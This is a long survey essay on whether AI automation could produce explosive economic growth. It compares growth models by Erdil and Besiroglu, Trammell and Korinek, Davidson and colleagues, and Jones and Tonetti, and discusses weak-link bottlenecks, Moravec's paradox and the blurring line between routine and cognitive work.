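In all these cases the supply of people ultimately limits growth. In the stronger version of the argument, AI removes that limit. A hospital that hires another radiologist takes one from somewhere else, and training a new one takes more than a decade. Once a developer has trained a model, anyone with access to it and enough chips can run another copy. If AI could do everything workers do, an economy could increase its labor the way it now increases its stock of machines, by investing.

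Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, examine whether AI could cause explosive growth, which they define as world output exceeding its previous peak by at least 30% within a year, roughly ten times the usual rate. Their main argument starts from the premise that a country with twice as many factories, machines and workers would produce about twice as much. Today investment can double the machines but not the workers, so each new machine has fewer people to run it and adds less. If chips and robots did the workers' jobs, investment could double everything. The larger economy would also do more research, and a new idea costs nothing extra to use in a second factory. Doubling the inputs would then more than double output, and the extra output would pay for the next doubling.

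The condition for this is short. Let b be the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines rises by 1% and ideas stay the same. Growth keeps accelerating if

b + r > 1

If r is 0.32, the figure Erdil and Besiroglu take from Bloom and colleagues, b has to exceed 0.68. In today's economy b is about one third, so r + b is about 0.65 and growth stays steady. If machines could do all the work, b would be close to one. It would fall slightly short because land and minerals also earn income, but Trammell and Korinek put that share under 5%, so b would be about 0.95 and r + b about 1.27.

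Trammell and Korinek distinguish automating production from automating research, and find that automating production matters more than the argument so far might suggest.

| What machines do without people | Long-run growth, if r is one third |
|---|---|
| Research only | Half again as fast as before while the population grows, but not sustained if it doesn't |
| Production only, with 5% of income going to natural resources | About 20 times the growth rate of productivity, instead of about 1.5 times |
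| Both | Keeps accelerating until some other limit binds |

With productivity growing by 1% a year, automating production alone would raise output growth from about 1.5% to about 20%. Automating research alone would give a burst of fast progress and then a modest lasting gain. Baily and colleagues' original argument stresses invention, but in these models explosive growth comes mainly from machines that can build more machines. That requires robots as well as language models. Trammell and Korinek add that a burst of automated research might produce the robots.

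### How many copies, and how good?

Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate whether copying labor would be affordable. Assuming that a human brain performs roughly a million billion operations a second, they calculate that an AI worker would cost about $15,000 to build at 2023 hardware prices. At that cost, an economy that invests 20% of its output, as many Western countries have done, could grow by 30% a year without any new ideas. By their formula, the same growth would require investing 46% of output if an AI worker cost $50,000, and all of it at $150,000. The $15,000 figure also assumes software that uses computation as efficiently as a brain and can do an average worker's job, including the physical parts.

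The numbers are more striking for research alone because research employs so few people. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia graphics chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if the software were as capable and efficient as a human brain. The stock of chips had been doubling about every ten months. Diminishing returns are still severe. With r at one third, doubling the world's research effort eventually raises the stock of ideas by only 26%.

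Copying might raise r itself. As countries have expanded their research workforces, they have hired people with less talent for research, which lowers the measured return to effort. A laboratory that can copy its best system avoids this problem. Trammell and Korinek cite Ekerdt and Wu's estimate that r is about 3/5 after removing this effect. They add that one large system whose parts share information quickly might outperform many separate minds that communicate only by talking and writing.

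Numbers can't always make up for quality, though. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the standard model of research implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led work on OpenAI's early GPT models. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of computation on those tasks. More chips and faster software increase only the amount of work done. If AI can't yet choose a promising research question, a million copies may not be able to either.

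Copies may also lack information. Firms learn much of what they know about production by doing it, and researchers, human or digital, may need a steady supply of this knowledge. Trammell and Korinek suggest that this knowledge could become the next bottleneck once research is automated. In that case, research would speed up only as fast as the economy around it.

### Feedback loops in AI research

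The return to research effort varies widely between fields. It has been much higher in computer chips and AI software than in the economy as a whole, and these two fields determine how many digital workers a given budget can buy.

| Field | Estimate of r | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | About 1/3 | Based on human researchers |
| US economy, without the decline in average talent | About 3/5 | Depends on how one measures talent |
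| Computer chips | About 5 | Ignores help from discoveries in other industries |
| AI software | Above 1 | Ignores other inputs, such as computing power |

If r is above one in a field whose product can do that field's own research, each round of progress speeds up the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes several ideas that people tend to confuse. A feedback loop means only that today's output helps to produce tomorrow's, and most technologies have one. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress speeds up even if the outside supply of people and computing power stays fixed. An intelligence explosion, in the paper's strict sense, means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Evidence of a feedback loop in AI research therefore does not prove that there is an intelligence explosion.

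Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*, put such loops into a model of the whole economy. Better software makes chip designers more productive, better chips run more AI researchers, and higher output funds more of both. In the model, growth would keep accelerating if AI took over only 13% of the tasks in every sector, including research. At 8%, the steady growth rate would double. Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far toward the threshold for accelerating growth as automating a task in ordinary production. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, and output goes to infinity within six years.

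Davidson, Halperin and colleagues set out the limits of their results in a shorter article, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. The 13% threshold assumes that σ equals one, so that no human task can hold the economy back, but they think such bottlenecks are important. Fast enough automation could offset the bottlenecks, but then the outcome depends on the pace of automation and the 13% threshold is not very informative. Even past the threshold, the acceleration may take many decades to become dramatic. They call the result "a statement about possibility". One of them, Korinek, now works at an institute run by the AI developer Anthropic, but he did this research before he moved there.

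Estimates of the odds are mostly informed guesses. Forethought, a research organization where Davidson works, estimates that once AI has automated AI research, better software alone would have about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress, compared with about 65% for better chip technology alone and 80% for more chip production alone. Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not. They warn against confidence in that figure because it extends economic models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

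Trammell and Korinek acknowledge that data up to 2025 showed no sign of such a change. Growth had not risen, and spending on information technology had not come to dominate investment. They argue that a takeoff starting inside research would give little warning in economic statistics. That is correct, but it also means that the statistics can't support the theory until very late, so any earlier evidence has to come from research itself.

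### Software spreads faster than machinery

The speed of adoption is another reason to expect generative AI to differ from earlier automation. Baily and colleagues point out that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, and that those users needed only an internet connection, without new equipment or special commands. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) similarly contrasts farming and industry, which changed a few sectors and regions first, with generative AI, which reached customer service, programming, design and education at about the same time.

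By 2026 this view had wide support among economists. Brynjolfsson and Korinek helped organize Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement signed by more than 200 people, including sixteen Nobel laureates. The signers wrote that AI could bring a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame" (quoted by AP). They presented this as a possibility, and Korinek compared the position of economists to driving in fog, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

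Giving people access to software is only the first part of adoption. Firms usually have to reorganize before a general-purpose technology pays off, and the cost of reorganizing can lower measured productivity in the meantime. Baily, Byrne and colleagues note that the main inventions behind modern computers existed by the end of the 1940s, but the surge in productivity came some fifty years later. Generative AI also needs heavy equipment, but it sits in data centers that the users don't own.

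Fast adoption doesn't make growth last, either, because it only delivers the 18% gain from the production channel in fewer years. But it could help later advances in the core technology reach the economy quickly, as long as research keeps producing them. A factory may keep a welding robot for fifteen years, but a firm that pays for a model by the month can have the next version soon after its release.

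## The case that AI is one more wave of automation

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. That period included electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Several of these spread through the whole economy, and better scientific instruments took over parts of research, both of which people now expect of AI. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay on AI, quotes Jones as finding that "apparently none of these innovations changed" the long-run growth rate.

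This record may mean that such inventions never speed up growth, or that growth would have slowed without them because new ideas keep getting harder to find. Jones considers the second reading pessimistic but possible. If it is right, AI may be the latest invention that keeps growth at 2% for a while longer.

Neither reading settles much, because a century and a half contains only a handful of technologies on this scale, and none of them could do a large part of a researcher's work. Jones also thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. The case is therefore more useful as an argument about how soon AI will speed up growth, granting that it will. Jones and Tonetti try to estimate the timing with a model that includes both the feedback from automation to new ideas and the weak links that hold output back.

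### How automation feeds on itself

In the model of Jones and Tonetti, a person or a machine can do any task, and σ is 0.3, so every task is essential. How good each of them is depends on the stock of ideas:

machine's productivity at a task = (ideas)^θₖ × suitability of the task for machines

person's productivity at a task = (ideas)^θₗ

The exponent θₖ is much larger than θₗ, so new ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people. A firm automates a task once the machine's advantage over a worker exceeds the ratio of the machine's cost to the wage. As ideas accumulate and wages rise, firms automate tasks that are less and less suited to machines.

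The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which produces new ideas. Jones and Tonetti use the usual idea production function, with λ at 1 and φ at −2, so ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. Research uses the same goods and services as everything else, so automating production also automates research. In what Jones and Tonetti call a flywheel, new ideas improve machines, better machines lead to more automated tasks and higher output, and higher output increases research spending.

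They fit the model to the US record. By their estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. These figures show how quickly the remaining tasks become less suitable for machines. They also assume, "via introspection", that people get 0.5% better each year at the tasks machines don't do. The rate sounds low partly because it leaves out the effect of more schooling. They also ask whether a graduate without a computer writes essays or inverts matrices much better today than in 1950.

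### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti run the model forward from 2020 under two scenarios. In the first, AI continues past patterns, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across the private business sector since 1950. In the second, AI breaks with the past, and machines in every industry, including farming, hospitals and construction, improve as fast as they did in computer and electronics manufacturing, where they outpaced people by 9.5 points a year.

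| | AI continues past patterns | Every machine improves as computers did |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | About 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% by 2030, 9.6% by 2040 |
| Income compared with the old trend | 3% higher in 2040, 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| Explosion | Not in this century | Before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

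Even in the slow case the change is permanent, because growth rises for at least fifty years. But people living through it would notice little. After forty years, income would be 13% above trend, which is about the gain from six years of ordinary growth.

In the fast case, growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, about twice the usual US rate. Trammell and Korinek found no rise in growth in data up to 2025, so the economy was evidently not on this path in 2020. The dates make more sense as years counted from whenever such a break in growth happens. Growth would then be about 6% after ten years and nearly 10% after twenty, and it would explode within forty.

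These figures come from a March 2026 draft marked "the numbers may change", and some are not quite consistent. If growth rose steadily from 2% in 2020 to 2.5% in 2075, income in 2060 would be only about 8% above trend, so one of the two figures may be left over from an earlier draft. The results have moved in both directions.

| | Past patterns: income above trend in 2040 | Past patterns: income above trend in 2060 | Fast case: growth in 2040 |
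|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, February talk | 4% | 19% | No fast case |
| Jones and Tonetti, March draft | 3% | 13% | 9.6% |
| Jones, May talk | 4% | 15% | 13% |

A newer version appeared by the summer. It sets σ at 0.2 and fast-case growth at 13% in 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after one of Jones's talks. A lower σ alone would slow growth, so Jones and Tonetti probably changed other inputs too. The fast case changed a lot between versions, with little change in the slow case.

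The lower σ probably also explains a figure from Jones's essay. Conversable Economist reports that replacing all cognitive labor, taken as half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19%. The formula for tasks that become free gives the same figure when σ is 0.2 and the freed workers stay idle. By coincidence, it also gives 19% when the tasks are one third of costs and σ is 0.3. If all the workers freed from cognitive labor moved to the remaining tasks, output would be 2.4 times its original level, so the gain is "modest," the word in the post's title, only if they move slowly.

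### Why the acceleration is slow

Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of the feedback in one number, Φ. Suppose output rises by 1%. Research spending rises by 1% as well, and with r, the long-run return to research effort, at one third, the stock of ideas eventually rises by a third of a percent. The new ideas improve people a little and machines a lot, and firms spend part of the extra income on more machines. Φ is the percentage by which income per person has risen by the end of this chain:

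Φ = r × (θₗ + θₖ × s/(1−s))

Here s is capital's long-run share of income, just over 36%, so s/(1−s) is about 0.57. Jones and Tonetti put θₗ at 0.5. The value of θₖ has to be 4.13 to match the past record and 9.96 to match computers.

Past patterns: Φ = 1/3 × (0.5 + 4.13 × 0.57) = 0.95

Computers: Φ = 1/3 × (0.5 + 9.96 × 0.57) = 2.06

When Φ is below one, each round of feedback adds less than the round before. An extra 1% of output leads to another 0.95%, then 0.90%, and so on, until the rounds add up to about 20%. Growth then settles at a steady rate that depends on how fast the population grows:

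long-run growth of income per person = Φ × population growth / (1−Φ)

With the population growing by 1% a year, this comes to long-run growth of 19% a year. That rate is surprisingly high for the cautious case, but it depends heavily on the exact value of Φ. It would be 9% if Φ were 0.90 and 32% if Φ were 0.97. The economy also approaches its long-run rate so slowly that growth is still below 3% in the second half of this century.

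When Φ is above one, each round adds more than the last, and growth keeps accelerating until the model gives infinite income. Jones and Tonetti offer a rough formula for how long this takes:

years until income is infinite = 1 / ((Φ−1) × initial growth rate)

For the computer case, the formula gives about 22 years. The full simulation gives closer to 40 because it includes the shrinking set of tasks that people still do, which the formula leaves out. Those tasks hold output back until firms have automated nearly all of them. Infinite income is impossible, so the model no longer describes a real economy at that point, and other limits, such as energy, would matter well before then.

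### Whether people keep the last tasks

The simulations also depend on a question that no past data can answer: can machines eventually do everything? Jones and Tonetti run three cases.

| Tasks that machines can eventually do | Capital's share of income in the long run | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | Rises to 100% | Explodes |
| All but 3% | Falls to zero | 0.5% a year |
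| All but a share that shrinks toward zero without reaching it | Stays near 36% | 19% a year on past patterns, explodes if machines improve as computers did |

If machines can do everything, no weak link remains, and all income goes to the owners of machines. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, reported from a February talk by Jones and Tonetti that, on past patterns, income becomes infinite only after about two centuries.

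The middle row, where people always do 3% of the tasks, shows an extreme case of Baumol's cost disease. Machines produce nearly everything, yet almost all income goes to workers. The work of machines becomes so plentiful that an extra unit is worth almost nothing, while work such as teaching kindergarten or negotiating a delicate business deal stays scarce. Growth falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at this scarce work.

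The third case resembles the economy of steady automation that Aghion and colleagues modeled, except that growth can rise even though the division of income doesn't change.

If past patterns continue, the three paths will be indistinguishable for the next 75 years. A forecast for 2060 therefore doesn't require a view on whether machines will ever be able to look after a confused dementia patient overnight, and decades of ordinary growth wouldn't show that there is a limit to automation. If machines improve as fast as computers did, the question matters much sooner, because growth would either explode or fade around the middle of this century, depending on whether there is a limit.

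Jones also argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward, because an attacker has to break only one link. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system long before it makes the average person noticeably richer.

### When physical work can't keep up

Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas improve machines at the same rate on every task, so no weak links remain once every task is automated. This assumption is optimistic. Software has improved much faster than excavators, and slowly improving machines could still limit output in an economy without human workers.

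Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, build a model around this difference. They are an AI expert and an economist, and they wanted to explain why their professions expect such different things. They divide the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector, which contains every task that someone could do remotely. This differs from dividing manual from cognitive work, because the physical sector includes tasks that demand a great deal of thought but that someone has to do in person, such as surgery, arguing a case in court and teaching in a classroom.

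In Kording and Marinescu's model, output combines intelligence and physical production with an elasticity of substitution below one, so each needs the other. If AI capital grows quickly while physical production stays fixed, each further unit of intelligence adds less, and eventually almost nothing. They call this intelligence saturation. A better controller helps a car plant waste fewer parts, but the line can't run faster than its machines allow. Better teaching materials still need a teacher who can manage the class, and American school districts that taught online during the pandemic fared significantly worse than the others.

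Firms automate intelligence tasks first, so AI also pushes workers toward the physical sector. In the main simulation, wages rise at first because output grows, then fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. If AI capital doubles every six months, wages instead rise throughout the period of automation and then level off.

Returns to intelligence may level off early or only after an enormous increase in output, depending on the elasticity of substitution. Kording and Marinescu take theirs from a study of manufacturing whose estimates lie between 0.5 and 0.7. Intelligence tasks could plausibly account for half of all costs, given that 60% of American workers could work from home at the height of the pandemic. If they do, and physical production is fixed, making those tasks free would double output at an elasticity of 0.5 and increase it fivefold at 0.7. At Jones and Tonetti's 0.3,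 output would rise by 35%.

The direct evidence for saturation is thin. Kording and Marinescu point out that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, and that among the very highest earners cognitive ability declines slightly with income. But differences in earnings between individuals are a poor guide to what the whole economy would gain from more intelligence. They also cite the falling productivity of research. Saturation could explain that decline, but it could be explained equally well by the easy ideas having already been found, which does not involve a shortage of physical inputs.

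The bigger limitation is deliberate. The model treats AI as one input to production, not as something that improves technology in general. More intelligence never leads to a better robot or a cheaper power plant, so the physical sector can't catch up. This assumption is reasonable over a few years, when a factory's equipment is more or less fixed. Over decades, it leaves out AI's effect on innovation, on which the case for lasting growth depends.

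### Aiming research at the bottlenecks

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* lists several things that Jones and Tonetti leave out, each of which might make growth faster. One is that inventors can choose what to work on, and the bottleneck tasks become more valuable to improve as their share of firms' spending grows. Jones and Tonetti's model instead has a single stock of ideas, which raises productivity at all tasks.

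Inventors have long had this incentive. Hospitals and schools have taken a rising share of spending for decades, and anyone who had found a way to make nursing or teaching much more productive would have earned a fortune. Jones and Tonetti fit their model to a period when this incentive already existed, so their estimates include whatever success inventors had. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, where progress has been slow despite the huge reward. More than twenty years have passed since DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless cars.

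AI could still make a difference if it can do things that earlier research tools couldn't, such as tutoring a child one to one. But that argument would depend on what the technology can do, since the reward for doing those things already existed.

### AI that improves AI

Another reply is that a model with only one kind of idea can't represent AI that speeds up AI research in particular. Davidson and colleagues treat software and chips separately, but they set σ at one, which removes the weak links. The disagreement is over whether it matters more to leave out the weak links or the separate kinds of idea.

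The formula for free tasks suggests that if σ is 0.3 and remote work makes up a third of costs, doing all of that work perfectly and for free would raise output by at most 78%. Further self-improvement in remote work would then add nothing. To get more growth, the AI would have to make people or machines better at physical tasks, for example by designing robots that firms can afford. Self-improvement could make this happen sooner, but a better robot would still have to be tested and manufactured in the physical world.

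### Digital workers

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* also suggests adding digital labor as a third factor of production:

output of a task = work done by machines + work done by people + work done by digital workers

Investment can increase the number of digital workers, which might relieve the shortage of human ones, but in the model this is a small change. Jones and Tonetti show that inventing another way to do a task has the same effect as making machines or people more productive at it, because firms use whichever way is cheapest. If digital workers can do the bottleneck tasks, automation speeds up, which the fast simulation already represents. Adding more of them doesn't help with the bottleneck if they can't do those tasks.

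The equation leaves out people and machines doing a task together. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a computer never makes a nurse better at nursing. It raises her wage only because other tasks get cheaper. If AI makes people faster at the tasks they keep, the weak links improve, and the 0.5% a year is too low. If some tasks always need people, this number alone sets long-run growth, so raising it to 1.5% would triple the rate. The past gives only weak support for a higher number. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people's improvement and all other sources of productivity together added at most about −0.1% a year since 1950. But that limit rises to 1.1% if machines took over tasks at only half the speed in ChatGPT's figures.

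### Old parameters in a new economy

The most general objection is that estimates from past decades may no longer hold. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ, or choose better experiments, which would raise λ. Either change would raise r.

A small change in φ would make growth in the slow case eventually explode. Φ reaches one when r is 0.35 instead of 0.33, which requires φ to be about −1.86 instead of −2. Nobody knows φ that precisely, so economists can't say whether growth would eventually explode if past patterns continued. They can say more about the timing. The next table applies Jones and Tonetti's rough formula to an economy that starts with 2% growth and keeps the slow case's other parameters.

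| r, the return to research effort | Φ | Years until income is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (used by Jones and Tonetti) | 0.95 | Never |
| 1/2 | 1.43 | About 115 |
| 3/5 (the estimate that allows for declining average talent) | 1.72 | About 70 |
| 1 | 2.86 | About 27 |

The formula gave 22 years where the full simulation took nearly 40, so the real waits would probably be longer than the formula's estimates. Research would have to become about three times as responsive to effort for this route alone to bring an explosion within a generation. Improving φ would have very little effect in the 2030s, though its effect in the distant future would be large.

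How fast machines take over tasks matters much more for the coming decades. Bayesian Investor accepts the model but expects general-purpose robots to do ordinary physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. On this view σ hardly matters, because there will soon be no human weak links, and the remaining limits will be things like energy. The evidence is how quickly AI has taken on longer computer tasks, plus two papers on robots that learn to use their hands.

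The argument is weakest where it assumes that AI's progress on computer tasks will carry over to physical ones. Jones and Tonetti themselves cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find easy tends to be hard for machines. Humans evolved to walk, see and handle objects over millions of years, but have had almost no time to evolve an ability for chess. Machine learning has already weakened the paradox for vision. Growth models can't predict whether it will do the same for handling objects within a few years, because that depends on engineering.

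They can at least say what to look for. As long as people do some of the tasks and labor's share of income is steady, income in Jones and Tonetti's model grows roughly as follows:

growth = rate at which people improve + 1.43 × share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year

Economic growth of 30% a year would require machines to take over about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year. In the private business sector, they have taken over about 1.7% a year since 1950, and slightly less since 2000. Even in computer manufacturing, the figure is only about 4%. But the data behind these estimates end between 2017 and 2023, so they contain almost nothing about generative AI.

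## Whether routine and cognitive work can be separated

The claim that gains from automating routine tasks diminish while gains from automating reasoning continue depends on a fixed line between the two kinds of work. Many researchers who study AI and jobs no longer think the line is fixed. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (2025) calls the split between routine and nonroutine tasks insufficient, and *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of online freelancers in Kenya, proposes scoring tasks on five dimensions instead.

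Some objections rest on a misreading, though others are harder to answer. The policy report AI for Humanity treats work as routine if it is repetitive, and then raises the question of whether driving counts. Autor and colleagues instead treated work as routine if someone could write down the rules for doing it. A bus driver repeats the same route every day but still can't explain how to judge a gap in traffic.

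### A label that moves

Autor and colleagues tied their boundary between routine and nonroutine work to the technology of the time, writing that the need for explicit instructions was a binding constraint "at present". Their examples of nonroutine work included medical diagnosis, legal writing and truck driving, and software now does some of the work in all three. Susskind (2017), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, lists predictions that became outdated sooner. In 2003 economists named driving as hard to automate, and a driverless car appeared in 2005. In 2013 they named order-taking in restaurants, and two American chains announced 100,000 ordering tablets later that year. In 2015 the example was recognizing a bird from a glimpse, and an app for it came out within months.

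Some of these examples are weaker than others. The driverless cars of 2005 crossed a desert, not a city, and a tablet on a restaurant table shifts part of the waiter's job to the diner. But the examples still show a problem for the growth claim. If economists call a task routine once a machine can do it, then all past automation counts as routine and the automation of "cognitive" work is always still to come, so no evidence could count against the claim.

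Economists have two explanations for why the forecasts failed. In the first, the distinction between routine and non-routine tasks still holds, but learning software picks up the unwritten rules that people follow, which shows that the tasks were more routine than anyone had realized. Susskind thinks this is incomplete, because machines don't have to follow human rules. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by evaluating 200 million moves a second, which no human player does. A system that detects skin cancer as accurately as dermatologists drew on 129,450 past cases, more than a doctor could review in a lifetime.

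The effect on growth depends on which explanation is right. Software that only recovers what experts already know can make expert work cheap, but it can do little that the experts can't. Software that finds its own procedures may go further, and the case for faster invention depends on its doing so. Language models are hard to classify. They learn from what people have written, which suggests the first explanation. But computers "now know more than they can tell us", as Autor and Thompson write, and nobody can read the rules a language model has learned and compare them with a person's.

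Susskind proposes replacing "routine" with "routinisable", meaning that somebody can devise a procedure for a machine to follow. This drops the outdated requirement that the procedure resemble what a person does, but it also makes the term much less useful for prediction, since we usually learn that a task is routinisable when a machine does it.

The older distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks had the advantage that people could apply it without looking at what machines did. A task was routine if someone could write down its steps, and this test fitted nearly four decades of US data on which work shrank. But the test described the limits of programmed software, so we can no longer use it to identify which tasks are safe from software that learns.

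### How arithmetic became routine

Automating cognitive work is also not new. Software took over calculation and bookkeeping long before it could write an essay, and better search had already improved legal research when Autor and colleagues wrote. If automating cognitive work were enough to speed up growth, computers should already have done so. Arithmetic is a good test because it was once the work of educated people.

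People already disagreed in the 1750s about how much intellect calculation took. After the French mathematician Clairaut calculated when a comet would pass closest to the sun, his rival d'Alembert called the work "more laborious than deep", according to PSW Science's *The 2,132nd Meeting of the Society*. But Real Life's *Calculating Instruments* describes calculation as one of the highest expressions of the human mind until people mechanized it.

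The mechanization of calculation began without machines. After the French Revolution, the engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce enormous tables of logarithms and trigonometric values, and he organized the work like a pin factory. By his own account in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, four or five distinguished mathematicians did the analysis. Seven or eight experienced calculators then used the formulas to compute starting values for the top row of each sheet. A third group, about ninety people with no mathematical training, filled in the other 99 rows. Some of them were hairdressers who had lost their work because of the Revolution, according to History of Information's *de Prony Produces Mathematical Tables Calculated by Hairdressers Unemployed*.

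Charles Babbage, who designed early calculating engines, saw that a machine could replace the third group. In *On the economy of machinery and manufactures*, he argued that dividing labor works for mental as well as mechanical processes, because an employer can then buy exactly the skill each step requires. Replacing the third group took more than a century. The US Naval Observatory's report for 1903 lists staff by name under the title "Miscellaneous Computer", and people still calculated by hand alongside electronic computers in the 1960s, according to Digital Seams' *Computers that used to be human*.

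Prony's workers followed written rules before any machine could, because Prony had reorganized the job. Whether work is routine therefore depends partly on how managers organize it. Factories also reorganize physical work so that machines can do it. Autor and colleagues cite Herbert Simon's remark that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility, since a robot that can't cope with clutter may do well on a tidy assembly line. Social Europe's *Fewer routine jobs but more routine work* reports that jobs once considered nonroutine have become more routine over time. A laboratory could divide up research in the same way, and the steps it made routine would still be part of research.

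The historian Lorraine Daston gives the best reply to the claim that cognitive automation is nothing new. In *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (2018), she accepts that calculating machines widened the range of work that people did by fixed steps, but she calls this "a long way from making intelligence algorithmic". The four or five mathematicians at the top of Prony's pyramid were as necessary after the reorganization as before it. Computers made the work at the bottom almost free and left the top to people, so the top became the weak link that limits the gain. Generative AI would be different if it could also do the work at the top.

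### Most cognitive work is not invention

Even if AI can do that work, few people are employed to do it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) cites a count of over 100 million Americans in cognitive jobs. Most of them process claims, teach classes, sell things, manage staff or keep records.

Occupational data give a rough idea of the share of work that is inventive. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey for 2023, about 5.2 million people worked in computing and mathematics, 2.5 million in architecture and engineering, and 1.4 million in the sciences. Together they held about 6% of the 152 million jobs in the survey and, at about 1.6 times the average wage, earned about 10% of all wages. The count includes help-desk staff and surveyors, who invent little, and leaves out university professors and graphic designers, so it could be too high or too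 low. On this estimate, fewer than one in ten cognitive workers has a job in research or design.

These tasks account for about 7% of GDP if wages are two thirds of GDP. With σ at 0.3, automating them at no cost would raise output by about 3% if the freed workers stayed idle and about 10% if they all moved to other tasks. The rest of cognitive work is much larger, but automating it mainly gives a one-time increase in output.

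One reply is that inventive work matters out of proportion to its cost because everyone else uses the results. That is why gradually automating research could add about a third as much to growth as gradually automating all of production. Another is that a good deal of invention is done by people whose job titles don't reflect it. Baily and colleagues count the managers who bring new methods into their firms, and a nurse who finds a better way to hand over patients at the end of a shift has also invented something. Both replies suggest that the inventive part of cognitive work is more important, but they don't show that the rest is inventive.

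### Moravec's paradox and robots that learn

AI that controls robots would blur the line between routine and cognitive work by automating manual tasks. It hasn't done so already because seeing and moving are hard for computers. The roboticist Hans Moravec noted in the 1980s that computers could play checkers well but couldn't see or move about as well as a one-year-old. Our sense of effort is a poor guide to how much processing a task needs. Picking a cup out of a cluttered sink feels effortless because most of the seeing and grasping is unconscious.

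Moravec's paradox is closely related to Polanyi's point that we know more than we can tell. The skills that evolution gave us are mostly ones we can't explain, so programmers could not write rules for them. The World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2017) reports that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus asserted in 1972 that computers would never drive, and concludes that the old way of sorting tasks no longer works once machines can learn. In what Restrepo calls Moravec's work landscape, automation is a sea rising over the terrain of human tasks. So far it has mostly covered work whose steps people could write down.

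Automation in warehouses has followed the usual order. Software and handheld scanners first took over the tracking and pricing that once required training, leaving clerks to count and stock. Autor and Thompson report that Amazon now plans for robots to take over more than 500,000 of its warehouse jobs over the next few decades. If software that learns can run such robots, "cognitive" automation will include much manual work, such as construction and caregiving.

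Two differences would remain. Software that learns needs examples, and the world has far more recorded text than recordings of manual work. Somebody also has to build, power and repair each robot, whereas a firm can copy a program. For growth, it may be more useful to separate tasks that software can do alone from tasks that need a robot than to separate cognitive from manual work. Kording and Marinescu make a similar division between remote and physical tasks.

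### Codifiable and non-codifiable knowledge

Economists have proposed several replacements for the old classification of tasks. Ide and Talamàs keep its two-by-two table but ask whether the *knowledge* behind the work can be codified, and they name the technology that automates each group.

| | Codifiable | Non-codifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Robots | "Physical AI", a future prospect |
| Cognitive | Enterprise software | AI |

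The table is similar to that of Autor and colleagues, but the theory behind it is different. Codifiable knowledge spreads through manuals and databases, while non-codifiable knowledge stays in the heads of people with limited time, and firms organize themselves around the shortage of those people's time. AI relieves the shortage by storing non-codifiable knowledge in a form that machines can copy, though people still can't read it.

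In the model of Ide and Talamàs, everyone has a knowledge level between 0 and 1, and every project has a problem of random difficulty in the same range. A worker with knowledge 0.6 solves 60% of problems and needs help with the rest. If each request for help takes half a unit of an expert's time, five such workers take up all of one expert's time (5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1). If the expert's knowledge is 0.9, the team of six solves 4.5 problems, compared with 3.9 if all six worked alone.

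If firms can now run AI workers with knowledge 0.6, each costs only the 0.6 it could produce alone, because computing power is plentiful in the model. The expert supervises five of them, pays 3 in total and keeps 1.5. People with the same knowledge as the AI now compete with these cheap workers.

The effect on the least knowledgeable people depends on whether the AI can also work on its own or can only give advice. Suppose a person has knowledge 0.2 and an AI has knowledge 0.9. If the AI can also work on its own, its time is valuable and its help costs 0.36. The person keeps 0.54, which is still more than the 0.2 they would get working alone. If the AI can only give advice, its time has no other use, so its help is nearly free and the person keeps almost 0.9. But total output is lower, because the AI does no projects of its own.

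Some studies find that AI helps novices most, and others that it helps experts most. Ide and Talamàs suggest this is because the first group mostly studied AI that advises and the second mostly studied AI that does routine work. Dividing work into routine and cognitive can't predict this difference, because it treats AI systems with the same knowledge as the same technology. Ide and Talamàs's explanation fits the studies, but they proposed it after the studies were done. Their model also leaves out research and holds AI's knowledge fixed, so it explains a higher level of output rather than faster growth.

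### Expert and inexpert tasks

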